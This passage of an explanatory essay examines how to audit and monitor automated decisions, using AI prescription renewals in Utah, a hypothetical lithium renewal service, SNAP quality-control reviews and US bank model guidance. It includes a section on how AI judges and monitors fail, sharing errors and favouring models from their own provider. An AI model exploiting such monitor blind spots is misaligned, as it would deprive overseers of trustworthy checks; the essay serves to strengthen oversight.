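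How much this weakens the evidence depends on how errors arise. If the AI misreads labels, the problem will probably affect many drugs, and doctors can find it in any of them. But if it lacks a warning about one drug, only cases involving that drug can reveal the omission.

Utah's newer pilot for acne medicines has fewer patients in its early phases but checks the prescribing of each drug more thoroughly. HealthDay reports that doctors will review prescriptions for the first 100 patients of the company Nolla Health before release. They will review those for the next 400 patients weekly, after release, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Nolla's software may prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. The first phase therefore has 12 or 13 patients per drug on average, almost ten times as many as Doctronic's, although the medicines are much less dangerous.

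An organisation can use the error rate it can accept to work out how many cases to review before reducing checks. Suppose the renewal service would tolerate one unsafe renewal in 1,000 for its lithium patients. It would need to review 3,000 cases without finding an error, which would take 150 days at 20 cases a day. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the service would need to review twice as many cases.

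### Switching rules from factory inspection

A rule that required an error-free record would be useless for the renewal service as a whole. With a baseline error rate of 1%, the chance of 250 audits in a row without an error is 8%, and the chance of 1,000 is about one in 23,000. The service needs a rule that allows occasional errors but triggers a response when they become more frequent.

ISO 2859-1, the international standard for inspecting batches by counting defective items, has such rules. It gives inspectors three levels of checking and fixed conditions for moving between them:

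1. Inspection starts at the *normal* level.
2. If two lots fail within any five in a row, inspectors switch to *tightened* inspection, which usually means the same sample size with fewer defects allowed.
3. Five passes in a row on tightened inspection return the supplier to normal.
4. If a total of five lots fail on tightened inspection, inspectors *discontinue* acceptance until the supplier has fixed the problem. They then resume at the tightened level.
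5. After a long enough run of good lots on normal inspection, the inspectors may switch to *reduced* inspection, with samples about two-fifths as large. Production must be steady and the responsible authority must agree.
6. A single failed lot on reduced inspection restores normal inspection, as does irregular production.

A *switching score* tracks the run of good lots. It starts at zero, and the inspectors may reduce checking when it reaches 30. If a plan allows two or more defects, a lot adds three points if it would have passed even at the next stricter quality limit. Otherwise the score returns to zero, so the supplier needs ten such lots in a row. If a plan allows only one defect or none, each accepted lot adds two points, so the supplier needs 15 accepted lots in a row.

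The renewal service can treat each day's 2,000 renewals as a lot. The limits below are illustrative and do not come from the standard's tables.

| Level | Audits a day | The day passes with at most | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 3 wrong | Tighten after two failed days in five; reduce after ten days in a row with at most 2 wrong |
| Tightened | 100 | 2 wrong | Return to normal after five passes in a row; discontinue after five failures |
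| Reduced | 40 | 2 wrong | Return to normal after one failure |
| Discontinued | – | – | Doctors decide every renewal until the service has fixed the fault |

At baseline, about 2% of days fail normal inspection, so the service rarely tightens its checks by mistake. It qualifies for reduced inspection after 16 days on average. Reduced inspection saves 60 audits, or $600, a day.

The laboratory fault barely affects these results. It raises the error rate to 1.5%, at which about 6% of days fail. The faulty service would still get ten good days in a row after about 38 days on average and could then reduce its audits. With 40 audits a day, doctors would need ten days on average to see two of the renewals that the fault had made wrong, and by then it would have caused about 100 of them. With 100 audits a day, it would have caused 40 by the time they saw two.

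The service can guard against this by requiring a senior doctor's agreement before it reduces the audits. The doctor could read all the errors from the ten good days, usually about ten cases, and refuse if two seem to have the same cause.

The switching rules catch large faults, but slowly. If 5% of renewals are wrong, the service switches to tightened inspection after about three days and discontinues after another six. By then the fault has caused almost 700 extra wrong renewals. The service should therefore use the switching rules to decide how many renewals to audit, and a faster signal, such as Page's chart, to decide when to stop.

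Utah's agreement has no equivalent of the tightened level. Its phases only move forward as patients accumulate, and no number of errors automatically returns Doctronic to review before release. The state can still order that return, because it may impose further safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

### Events that restart the count

A clean audit record is evidence only about the system that was audited. If the renewal service changes the model, its first 3,000 audits apply to software that no longer makes the decisions. ISO 2859-1 covers this only loosely, through its condition that production must be steady, so the service should list in advance the events after which earlier audits no longer count.

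| Event | Cases for which the count restarts |
|---|---|
| Update to the model or rule | Every group of patients whose decisions the update could change |
| New data source, unit or format | Patients whose decisions use that data |
| New clinic or kind of patient | The new patients only |
| New law or medical guideline | Every decision it covers, from the day it takes effect |
| New medicine on the list | That medicine, and others it interacts with |
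| New reviewers, or new instructions for them | All cases, since a fall in errors may mean only that the reviewers have become more lenient |

Doctronic's agreement does not provide for a restart. Yet in its proposal, which is part of the agreement, the company promises regular updates to clinical guidelines and safety limits, and says that clinical outcomes will be used to train the AI. The system that reaches the 1,251st patient may therefore differ considerably from the one doctors checked in phase one. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may be able to significantly change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received.

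Restarting the audit count from zero after every update would make it almost impossible to reduce checking. If the service updates its software every week and audits 100 renewals a day, it never has more than 700 cases for the current version. Even if a week's audits found no errors, the service could conclude only that the error rate is below about 0.4%.

The service can keep some of the old evidence by running the new version on renewals that doctors have already audited. Suppose it replays 3,000 of these and the two versions disagree on 60. The old verdicts still apply to the other 2,940, so doctors need to read only the 60, which takes five hours. A replay can't cover situations that the old cases lack. Anthropic's idle-session bug, for instance, would have passed a replay that contained no session left idle for an hour.

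Some events happen without anyone at the service knowing. The laboratory didn't announce its new unit, so a change calendar would have had no entry to restart the count. An alarm from monitoring the incoming data should therefore restart the count for the patients concerned, at least until somebody has explained the change.

### When to pause

HMRC kept opening enquiries for about two weeks after it recognised its problem. An organisation can avoid arguing about whether to stop during an emergency if it agrees beforehand what will trigger a pause. For the renewal service, reasonable triggers would be:

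- one renewal that the software was never supposed to make, such as a controlled substance
- two wrong renewals with the same cause
- an alarm from Page's chart that staff can't explain within a day
- a failure of the logs or the monitoring itself, since a fault could then run unseen

The pause should cover the smallest group that certainly contains the fault. Reviewing all 2,000 daily renewals would take about 21 doctors. The affected laboratory accounts for only 100 renewals a day, which one doctor can review. If the doctors don't yet know what the wrong renewals have in common, the service has to choose between pausing a wide group and letting a known fault continue.

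A pause can be worthwhile even when the fault is uncertain. Reviewing one laboratory's renewals costs $1,000 a day, at $10 each. A real fault would produce 10 wrong renewals a day, each causing $1,000 of harm, for a total of $10,000. The service should therefore pause that laboratory's renewals if the chance of a real fault is greater than about 10%, or somewhat more once it counts the patients' waiting time. After two wrong renewals with the same strange change in creatinine, the chance is well above that threshold.

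Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report any complaint or harm to health that it learns of, but it sets no deadline for individual reports and no number of cases at which prescription renewals must stop. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. The agreement lapses if the state finds the plan inadequate. This procedure suits a late monthly report better than a fault that is causing unsafe renewals now. For such a fault, the state would have to use its general power to terminate the agreement.

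### From the pause to the cause

Once the renewals from the laboratory go to a doctor, the service has time to find out what went wrong. The doctors start with the two known cases and compare what the software received with what the laboratory sent. When they see 2.0 where they expected 175, they can ask the laboratory whether and when it changed its unit.

They should then test the explanation by multiplying the new results by 88.4 and running the rule again. If the unit is the cause, the unsafe renewals should become referrals to a doctor. If some remain unsafe, there is a second fault. The staff should also check which other rules use the same results, because an unaudited rule for diabetes medicines may have been making the same mistake.

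After the repair, the service can first let the rule recommend renewals for this laboratory while a doctor still approves them. Before the repair, about one in ten of these renewals was wrong. If the repair hadn't worked, the chance of 30 correct recommendations in a row would be only 4%, so the doctor can find out in less than a day whether the fault has gone. The service needs many more cases to show that the repair hasn't caused a new and rarer error, so these patients should return at the tightened level of checking.

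### Looking back over affected cases

The look-back can begin as soon as the service understands the cause, while engineers are still working on the repair. For the laboratory fault, it has these steps:

1. Find the first affected decision. This is the first renewal that used a result in the new unit, which may be much earlier than the first one the doctors caught.
2. List every renewal that could be affected, including those that look correct. Here that means all renewals based on the laboratory's results since that date.
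3. Run the corrected rule on the list to find the decisions that change.
4. Have doctors review those cases, beginning with the patients in most danger.
5. Contact the patients, stop or change their medicine if necessary and arrange blood tests.
6. Audit a random sample of renewals outside the list, in case the search was too narrow.
7. Record what happened to each patient, and keep trying those who don't answer.

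If the doctors recognise the fault after four days, the list has about 400 renewals and the corrected rule picks out around 40 of them. Reading those takes a doctor three hours and 20 minutes. If the log doesn't show which result each decision used, the doctors have to read all 8,000 renewals from those four days. That would take one doctor 667 hours, or 83 working days, and some patients would still be taking the wrong tablets during that time.

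The sample in the sixth step gives only limited reassurance. If doctors check 300 of the 7,600 renewals outside the list and find none with this fault, up to 1%, or 76, could still be affected. A larger sample lowers this upper limit. Searching other laboratories' records for the fault's typical sign, such as an implausibly low creatinine value, also helps.

A look-back should not depend on patients coming forward, because a patient whose kidneys are slowly getting worse may have no symptoms. HMRC could reinstate 5,327 Child Benefit payments because it ran a simple employment check on all open cases.

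### Keeping the people and the records

Taking decisions back requires doctors who can step in at short notice. A service that has dismissed everyone except its one auditor can take back 100 renewals a day, which is enough for a fault at one laboratory but not for a fault in the software itself. It could reserve hours with an outside clinic, or keep some doctors on other duties and recall them when needed. If it does neither, patients will run out of medicine during a full pause, so managers will be reluctant to order one even when they should.

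Utah's pharmacies provide a partial fallback during a pause. According to the state's May memorandum, pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of a medicine that isn't a controlled substance without the prescriber's approval, either for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. This would keep most patients supplied, but it would be wrong for someone whose tablets had become unsafe, because the pharmacist would be repeating the renewal with no more information than the AI had.

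Other doctors may not be able to absorb the work. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the pilot aims to help these patients, among others. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Dan Liljenquist of the hospital group Intermountain Health expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035. He sees this as a reason to use AI, but the retirements would also leave fewer people available to take decisions back.

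The service has to keep its records for longer than it could take to discover a fault. If kidney damage takes 90 days to appear and staff need another 30 to recognise a pattern, a service that deletes its logs after three months will have lost the first cases by then. The log should hold each input as it arrived, with its unit, date and source, as well as the version of the rule, the decision and any doctor's verdict.

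Doctronic has promised to log every decision point and to keep patient data no longer than continuity of care and quality assurance require. That limit is good for privacy but sets no definite retention period. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from the usual telehealth duty to make and keep medical records available to patients, so a review of past decisions would depend heavily on the company's own log.

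### Taking a decision back for good

Some decisions should return to people permanently even if nobody has found a fault. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about the drug's risks, not because the AI had made a mistake with it.

A person may also need to take a decision back because it comes up too rarely to check by sampling. If the renewal service handles a dangerous medicine only 20 times a year, collecting 300 cases takes 15 years, and even 300 without an error would show only that fewer than 1% are wrong. The software will have changed many times by then. A doctor can review all 20 renewals in less than two hours a year.

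## Whether the reviewer's verdict can be taken as the truth

Most of the detection delays calculated so far rest on the assumption that a doctor recognises every wrong renewal and never objects to a sound one. Real reviewers miss errors, as when a tired doctor overlooks an interaction between two medicines. They also disagree, because two competent doctors may want different evidence before renewing the same tablets. Sometimes they make the same mistake as the system they are checking. A doctor who sees only "creatinine 2.0", without a unit or earlier results, may misread it just as the software did.

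If a service knows how often its reviewers miss errors, it can correct its figures to account for them. It can find disagreements between reviewers by having two people read the same case. The most dangerous of these failures is when a reviewer makes the same mistake as the software, because the two agree and nobody checks the case further.

### Correcting for an imperfect reviewer

To correct its error rate, the service needs the reviewers' sensitivity and also their *specificity*, which is the chance that a reviewer accepts a sound decision as sound. Suppose the doctors have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, and they call 3% of the audited renewals wrong. The true error rate is

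true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives 0.02 / 0.79, or about 2.5%. In 1,000 audited renewals, about 25 are wrong. The doctors catch 20 of these and miss five, and they also object to about 10 of the 975 sound ones, which makes 30 objections.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges, and estimates the sensitivity and specificity from human-labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge does little better than guessing.

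The correction is unreliable when errors are rare, even with good reviewers. Doctors with a specificity of 0.99 will mark about 1% of renewals as wrong even if every one is sound, so a small mistake in the specificity can outweigh the real errors. At the renewal service's true error rate of 1%, and with sensitivity held at 0.8 as in the table, they would mark about 1.8% as wrong.

| Specificity the service assumes | Corrected rate if doctors call 3% wrong | Corrected rate if doctors call 1.8% wrong |
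|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.985 | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.98 | 1.3% | −0.3% |

An error rate can't be negative, so the last figure shows only that the assumed specificity is too low or that the sample was unusual. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If sensitivity were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the 1.0% in the second row would become 1.2%.

To know the specificity to within half a percentage point, the service would need about 1,500 renewals it knows are sound. Real calibration sets can be much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the language model GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs taken from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these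 results to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. With three mistakes in 94, the true specificity could be from about 91% to 99%. If a checker with the same measured accuracy called 3% of renewals wrong, the formula would give an error rate of −0.2%.

The correction improves the estimate but doesn't shorten the detection delay. When the laboratory fault raises the true error rate from 1% to 1.5%, the share of renewals these doctors call wrong rises only from 1.8% to 2.2%. The conventional test then needs about 7,500 audits instead of 2,800. At 100 audits a day, this takes 75 days instead of 28, and the fault causes 750 wrong renewals instead of 280. Objections to sound renewals account for most of the extra time. If the doctors missed a fifth of the errors but never objected to a sound renewal, the test would take about 35 days.

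Missed errors delay detection much less when the doctors ask why each renewal was wrong. If they catch 80% of wrong renewals (a sensitivity of 0.8), they need five days on average to see two cases with the same strange change in creatinine, compared with four days if they miss nothing.

### When competent reviewers disagree

When errors are rare, a high rate of agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they can identify those errors. Suppose two doctors with the accuracy above read the same 1,000 renewals, of which 1% are wrong, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on about 977 renewals. But each objects to about 18, and only six or seven of these are the same, so they agree on fewer than a quarter of the renewals that at least one of them calls wrong.

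Reviewers sometimes disagree about the standard rather than the facts. One doctor may accept a kidney test from ten months ago while another wants a new one, and neither has made a mistake. If both record only "wrong" or "right", the error rate will depend on who is on duty. Suppose one of five doctors leaves, and the replacement has a specificity of 0.97 instead of 0.99. The share of renewals called wrong rises by 0.4 percentage points. This is almost exactly what the laboratory fault adds, so a chart of the daily totals can't show which of the two caused the rise.

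The service can reduce this problem by writing down what counts as an error and giving reviewers a separate category for "more information needed". It can also track each doctor's rate of objections. If only one doctor's rate has risen, the cause is probably the doctor.

### AI models as judges

GPT-5.4 agreed with the reference labels on 152 of the 164 pairs (93%). This rate helps to show whether a single judge is useful, but we can't tell from it whether a second judge would catch what the first one misses, because that depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

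*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on 1,000 items that had reference labels. All nine were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges shared certain habits, such as choosing the label "contradiction" too often. That label accounted for 51% of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong, though it was the right answer for only 16.5% of all items.

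The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. Even a rule that sends a case to a person when any one of the nine objects would miss the 51 items.

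Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was just as high on the 414 questions where this was not suspected. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes. Forecasting differs from checking decisions, so the exact figure may not apply there.

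Replacing a language model with another type of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two cheaper decision models from different vendors. The two types of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. Passing cases from one type to the other brought only small gains, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated conventions in the labels or disagreement among the people who made them, and the experiment could not separate these causes.

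An AI judge may also favour models like itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each provider's most accurate model as a judge, marking other models' answers to multiple-choice questions against its own. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it chose the same one, so it can favour similar models without preferring a familiar style.

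This is a reason for the renewal service to avoid a checker built on the same model as the software it checks. If the software makes 20 stray errors a day and the checker would have made eight of them itself, the checker will catch at most 12. A checker from a different provider may reduce the overlap, but as the nine judges show, the service should measure the overlap before relying on that checker. A checker that reads a system's stated reasoning also depends on that reasoning remaining informative about what the system does.

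Shared errors also limit the Rogan and Gladen correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that an organisation can, in principle, measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them when it changes the system being judged. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both systems. If the new system comes from the judge's own provider, the judge may miss more of that system's errors, and correcting with the old sensitivity would then make the system look better than it is.

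### A few human labels and many machine verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this assumption by measuring the checker's mistakes on the current decisions. The checker judges all of them, and people judge a random part:

estimated rate = average AI verdict on all decisions + average (human verdict − AI verdict) on the audited part

A verdict counts as 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose the renewal service's checker catches 90% of wrong renewals and wrongly flags 0.2% of sound ones. In 30 days it flags 1.10% of 60,000 renewals. Doctors audit 3,000 of the 60,000 at random and find 36 wrong, or 1.20%. The checker flagged 38 of the same 3,000, or 1.27%, which is 0.07 percentage points too high. Subtracting that difference from the checker's 1.10% gives an estimated error rate of 1.03% for all 60,000 renewals.

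By chance, the doctors' sample contained a larger share of wrong renewals than the full set. The checker also flagged a larger share of the sample than of all renewals, and the correction uses that difference to remove most of the excess. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the checker is poor, as long as the sample is random and the doctors are right.

A poor checker can still make the estimate less precise than an audit by doctors alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the checker an adjustable weight, λ:

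estimated rate = average human verdict + λ × (average AI verdict on all decisions − average AI verdict on the audited part)

Setting λ to 1 gives the formula above, and setting it to 0 leaves out the checker. The table shows the 95% margin of error, in percentage points either way, for 3,000 audits at a true error rate of 1%.

| Evidence | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.36 | 0.36 |
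| Doctors and a checker that wrongly flags 0.2% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Doctors and a checker that wrongly flags 2% | 0.53 | 0.31 |

With the better checker and the best weight, 3,000 audits give as much precision as about 10,000 by doctors alone. With the other checker, they match only about 4,100. If the service gave that checker full weight, they would match fewer than 1,400, because its many mistaken flags would add more noise than information.

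### Monitoring with both kinds of verdict

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this estimate into an alarm. At each step, their monitor receives a few cases labelled by people and a larger number labelled only by an AI model. It then calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since monitoring began, and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the normal rate plus an agreed tolerance. The limit is anytime-valid, so staff can check it at every step. The monitor also adjusts λ based on how well the two kinds of label have matched in the last 60 steps.

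Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and other subjects. Each step supplied one human label and 15 unlabelled cases, and they allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. From step 200, they added harder questions that the model could not answer correctly. The average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280.

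| Model that supplied the machine labels | Average step of the alarm | Steps after the limit was passed |
|---|---|---|
| None, human labels only | About 530 | About 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

Since each step uses one human label, the last column is also the number of labels people had to supply during the delay. The strongest model saved about 80 of 250 labels, or nearly a third, while the weakest saved about 20. The gain was similarly modest in a test on increasingly noisy images, where the alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 for human labels alone. A monitor that used no human labels during the test raised no alarm in that time.

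The savings are smaller than 15 extra cases per step might suggest, because machine labels reduce the random variation in the estimate but widen the range of values it can take, and the guarantee has to allow for that range. When the labelling model was inaccurate, the method did about as well as human labels alone, though a version with a fixed λ could do worse.

The running average would also be slow to reveal a late fault. Suppose the renewal service tolerates a rise of 0.25 percentage points and has run for a year at 1%. After the laboratory fault begins, the average takes another year to rise by that much, even if the service knows about every error. The service could start a new average each month, but would then have to divide its false-alarm allowance among the months.

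### Double review of US food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits, and the states decide who receives them and how much. Each month, a state reviews a random sample of its cases. Its reviewers normally interview the household and check one month's income and expenses against documents and outside sources. The Food and Nutrition Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), then reviews some of these cases again. In fiscal year 2011, it re-reviewed 20,022 of the 51,959 cases the states had reviewed.

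The federal agency uses the differences it finds between the state's verdicts and its own to adjust each state's reported error rate. This resembles prediction-powered inference, with the state's verdict in place of the machine's and the federal verdict in place of the human's. The adjustment works only if the federal reviewers reach their own conclusions.

In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that neither level of review could be trusted. In all eight states it audited, consultants or committees had worked to reduce errors that the state's own reviewers had found. In one case, a household had received $164 too much. A consultant suggested averaging its child support over a longer period and asking about childcare costs that the household had never reported. The recorded error fell to $84. One state sent 53 such cases to its committee, which removed or reduced the errors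 in 16, and the state's error rate fell from 3.45% to 2.91%.

The reviewers gave this extra scrutiny only to cases in which they had found an error. More checking usually makes a verdict more accurate, but here it could only lower the error rate, because nobody looked as hard for errors in the cases that had passed. The states also had a reason to want a low rate, since the federal agency had paid more than $220 million in bonuses for accurate payments and imposed almost $27 million in penalties since 2004.

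In seven of the states, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before they hired a consultant and the year after. The Food and Nutrition Service objected that the audit had not documented other possible reasons for the decline. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained such sudden declines.

The federal reviewers should have caught the states' errors, but in 2011 they disagreed with the states in only 129 of the 20,022 cases (0.6%). The inspector general examined a random sample of 60 federal reviews and judged 27 (45%) inadequate. In ten of these, the federal reviewer had accepted an incorrect state decision. Federal reviewers often saw only the documents that the state chose to send, and one supervisor said that managers expected staff to accept the state's conclusion unless the file proved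 it wrong. Because the sample was small, the 45% figure has a margin of error of 13 percentage points either way. The true rate could be as low as about 32%, which would still be a serious failure.

The agency had recognised part of the problem by August 2005, when it told states not to use committees to reduce errors in cases still under review. Yet seven of the eight states were doing something similar when the inspector general visited. The agency's national office also checked the work of its regional reviewers. In 2012 and 2013 it found that 21% to 60% of the state cases it examined, depending on the region, had passed federal review incorrectly, but it did not require formal corrections.

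From April 2015 the Food and Nutrition Service examined the review systems of all 53 state agencies and could validate only 11. It therefore published no national error rate for 2015, according to USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates*. It could not calculate one for 2016 either, according to its *Provisions To Improve the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program's Quality Control System* (2023). The Service rewrote its handbook and retrained state and federal reviewers, and a 2018 law abolished the bonuses. Between 2017 and 2021, eight states and a contractor settled with the Department of Justice over claims that they had biased their reviews. Later rules tightened federal oversight of contractors and gave federal reviewers access to state computer systems.

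The 2023 proposal would also have required states to keep their reviewers independent of the managers responsible for the original decisions. The Food and Nutrition Service withdrew the proposal in January 2025, saying in its *Withdrawal* that it wanted to consider additional provisions.

USDA (2026) put the national error rate for fiscal year 2025 at 10.62%, compared with a reported 3.2% in 2013. Better measurement may explain part of the rise, but the programme's rules and the threshold for counting small errors have also changed. Grocery Dive reports that from fiscal year 2028, states with an error rate above 6% must pay at least 5% of the cost of benefits. Such a state would owe at least $50 million if it distributed $1 billion a year, so it has a strong reason to make fewer errors or to report fewer.

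### Blind review, planted cases and second readings

In a *blind review*, the reviewer reaches a verdict without knowing what the software or an earlier reviewer decided. This is difficult in the renewal service's audits, because a doctor who audits only automated renewals knows that the software approved them all. The service can mix in some requests that the software passed to a doctor and hide the software's decision in every case.

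Hiding the verdict is not enough if the person under review supplies the evidence, as happened in SNAP. Doctors need the original laboratory report, not the software's summary. They should also be able to ask for advice without inviting pressure. Guidance from the Food and Nutrition Service (2021) told state reviewers to leave out case details when asking eligibility policy staff how a rule applies. Staff who had worked on a case's eligibility could not review it.

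Planting cases with known answers is a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss. If doctors catch 48 of 60 planted errors, their estimated sensitivity is 0.8, plus or minus about 0.1. The service should also plant sound renewals that look suspicious, or doctors may learn to object whenever a case seems odd. But results on these suspicious-looking cases can't establish doctors' specificity on ordinary renewals, which are less likely to provoke a mistaken objection.

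A second reading is a better way to tell which objections are right. Suppose doctors audit 3,000 renewals, 30 of which are wrong, and object to 54, rightly in 24 cases and mistakenly in 30. A second doctor rereads those 54 mixed with 54 that the first doctors accepted, without knowing which are in dispute. Reading all 108 takes nine hours. When the two verdicts on a case differ, the doctors settle it together from the full record.

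If this removes all 30 mistaken objections, 24 errors remain and the error rate appears to be 0.8%. This is too low, because the first doctors also missed six errors, which the second doctor is unlikely to have seen. The SNAP committees produced the same kind of bias, and a second review of Utah's prescription pilot would too if it covered only the disagreements. The service can use the planted cases to correct for the missed errors. Dividing 24 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 30 errors, or 1.0%. If the true sensitivity is between 0.7 and 0.9, the corrected rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, before allowing for chance in the sample.

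Reading accepted cases again can also expose errors that nobody thought to plant. But even if 300 second readings find no errors, the error rate among accepted cases could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three.

None of these measures will reveal a mistake that both doctors and the software make. To detect one, the service needs evidence that none of them used. Every month, it could send one patient from each of its 20 laboratories for a repeat blood test at a different laboratory. If the first laboratory reports a creatinine of 2.0 and the second reports 175, the change of unit is obvious. If the fault begins at a random point in the month, the next repeat test comes about 15 days later on average, by which time the fault has caused about 150 wrong renewals.

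## Who decides how much monitoring is enough

Audits, second readings and repeat blood tests at a second laboratory all cost money, and somebody has to decide how many are enough. So far the renewal service has decided for itself. A regulator could decide instead by setting the audit fraction, the detection window or a chart's alarm threshold.

### The case for each side

Organisations argue that they know their own decisions best. Many of the practitioners and papers that Rao and colleagues consulted made the similar point that useful monitoring depends heavily on what a system is for. The earlier formula for the best audit fraction supports this view. The table applies the formula to the heating grants and the lithium renewals, assuming that audits cost $10 each, two faults occur a year and reviewers miss nothing.

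| | Heating grants | Renewals for lithium patients |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 2,000 | 20 |
| Harm from each wrong decision | $50 | $20,000 |
| Best audit fraction | 0.4%, or 7 a day | 74%, or 15 a day |
| Daily cost of audits and faults at the best fraction | About $150 | About $300 |
| Daily cost at a fixed 5% | About $1,000 | About $2,200 |

A regulator that required a 5% audit rate everywhere would make monitoring about seven times as expensive as necessary in both cases. The grants office would waste money on audits, and the lithium patients would suffer harm that more audits could have prevented.

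Supporters of outside rules reply that an organisation pays for every audit but bears only part of the harm from a fault. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, although about 14,400 eligible families had temporarily lost their Child Benefit. If the renewal service bears 1% of the $1,000 of harm from each wrong renewal and patients bear the rest, the service minimises its own costs by running three audits a day instead of 33. This raises the combined daily cost to the service and its patients from $660 to about $3,300.

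Making the service pay for all the harm would correct this only if the harm were discovered. A service that never finds a fault may never have to pay for it, while one that looks carefully has to pay for a look-back and may face press coverage. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that AI companies have little incentive to worry about harm to others or to report incidents. One asked how anybody could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

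### US banks set their own intervals

In April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) left most of these choices to the banks. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7.

Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 gives no interval. How often a bank monitors a model depends on the kind of model, the new data available and the model's *materiality*, which combines its purpose with its weight in the bank's business decisions. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The bank also sets its own performance thresholds and decides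 whether to adjust or rebuild a model that stays outside them.

The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance does not cover some automated decisions. Suppose a bank's software refuses every loan applicant whose yearly income is below a fixed sum, and a data feed starts to supply monthly income instead. This fault resembles the laboratory's change of unit, but the guidance does not count the rule as a model if no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies it.

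SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The agencies said both were too new and changing too fast to include, and left each bank to control them through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to resolve many concerns about AI agents on their own. A second article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, suggests that the agencies held back because the technology is changing too quickly for a fixed framework. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, but a weaker reason not to set a detection window, because wrongly losing a loan harms a customer just as much when the software is new.

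The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, announced a plan to request information about banks' use of AI. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* notes that such a request imposes no new rules.

### Examiners with questions but no numbers

On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its bank examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The OCC asks examiners to give more weight to the consequences of a failure than to the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

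The supervisory framework for AI in banking from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has four risk tiers. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), an examiner weighs seven factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how much the system does without a person. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier.

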